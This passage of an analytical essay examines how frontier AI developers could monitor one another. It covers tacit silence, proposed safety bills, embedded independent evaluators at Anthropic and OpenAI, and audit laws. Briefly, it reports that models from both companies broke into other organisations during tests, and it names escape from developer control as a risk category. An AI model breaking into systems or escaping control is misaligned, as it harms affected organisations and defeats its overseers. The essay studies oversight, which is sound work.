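Alphabet would therefore have the strongest incentive to monitor, like the large member in Olson's theory. It supplies Anthropic with computing power, so it may know more about Anthropic than other rivals do. But it also owns shares in Anthropic and would lose money by exposing a serious fault there. Alphabet would also be the hardest member for the others to discipline.

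### Shared interests in silence and in the rules

An agreement among all five companies to hide a disaster would be hard to keep, because they compete fiercely, their employees move between them, and some employees talk to reporters. Tacit cooperation is more plausible. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models break into other organisations during tests in the same few months, so either company would have invited questions about its own tests by criticising the other's. Each could reach that conclusion without communicating with the other, so a regulator would have no side contract to find.

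Developers might also work together to keep safety rules weak. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* describes a bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if there was an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. AI companies might pay the evaluators who decide whether these conditions are met. Anthropic defended the proposals as sensible and said it had advocated them since June.

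Leading developers have also asked for tougher rules. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider requiring audits and letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could absorb the fixed costs more easily than start-ups. The head of the Federal Trade Commission had already warned against using safety concerns to build an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

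One test of such a proposal is how much it would burden the companies that support it. Amodei also suggested that developers should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. That would slow the leading developers most, since they have the best models, and it would do little to keep out a small company that builds specialised models. Sacks's criticism applies better to compulsory audits.

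### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers could admit a neutral inspector to avoid revealing their secrets to rivals. On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Six days later more than a hundred researchers and other specialists signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories wanted evaluators to control their own publications, to have no other significant business with the developer, and to receive no payment that depends on their findings.

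Anthropic went further than OpenAI in carrying out its pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo, drawing on NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

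| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
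| If the company withholds something | METR can question redactions publicly | Apollo can explain publicly how the limits affected its conclusions |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of organisations but argues that the access falls short of what Altman promised. One term he quotes bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports an objection from Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

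The evaluators also vary in independence. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends. Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting. Another evaluator at Anthropic is the consulting company Accenture. The expected investment is at least $1 billion from each company over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models to businesses, which is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition about other business.

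Anthropic's share alone is at least $200 million a year, more than six times the cost of the monitoring team in the earlier example, so cost does not seem to prevent closer monitoring. Developers are more worried about protecting their secrets. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks.

An evaluator that works at several companies could notice that one is falling behind, much as a clearinghouse examiner could see when a firm had borrowed from several banks. METR is well placed to do this because it works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the team embedded there. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture because evaluators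 may work for other companies. These precautions protect secrets but make it harder to compare companies.

### From pledges to duties

The White House accord commits its signatories to four layers of checks: controls during training and use, internal teams that test those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits. It has no formal means of enforcement. The auditors report to the audited company's committee, and Baker Botts' account of the accord mentions no duty to show the reports to anyone else. A rival that shared liability for that company's failures might therefore not learn of a bad audit.

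Illinois's audit law makes at least part of this a legal duty. But requiring an audit does not by itself make the auditor independent, and the objection in the Institute for Law & AI's essay applies wherever developers choose and pay the people who check them. Australia plans to require independent evaluation and rapid incident reporting, with a new regulator and significant penalties. It had not published draft legislation when it announced the plan, so it is too early to judge how strict the rules will be.

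### What peers could add

Developers could still help, because they know better than most officials how a safety test can go wrong. The 2025 exercise found faults without revealing anything about training, and developers could repeat it with every new model. Shared liability would give them a reason to do so even when they were on bad terms.

It could also change who hires the evaluators. If A's four peers chose and paid for the team that examined A, each would pay $7.5 million a year and save $50 million, and A could not pick a lenient team. The peers would want a competent team because they would share the cost of anything it missed. The team could report A's risks to the peers without revealing A's secrets. The peers might still push the team to exaggerate those risks, so A would need a way to appeal.

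This arrangement would be delegated monitoring, which is more promising than having developers inspect one another directly. There are few enough American developers for them to organise it. Their penalties are weak, but a legislature could strengthen them by making membership or insurance a condition of operating, as the law already does for brokers.

Of the conditions for peer monitoring, the ability to observe one another is the one frontier developers are furthest from meeting. A law could force them to open their training records to competitors, but this would reveal the secrets on which they compete. Tougher penalties would not help while rivals lacked the evidence to tell a careless developer from a careful one, and might lead to more false accusations. Evaluators can see more than rivals can, but their published reports may omit the most important part. Under the terms in Transluce's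 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, but the public report cannot include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models a rival facing a $100 billion bill would most want to know about.
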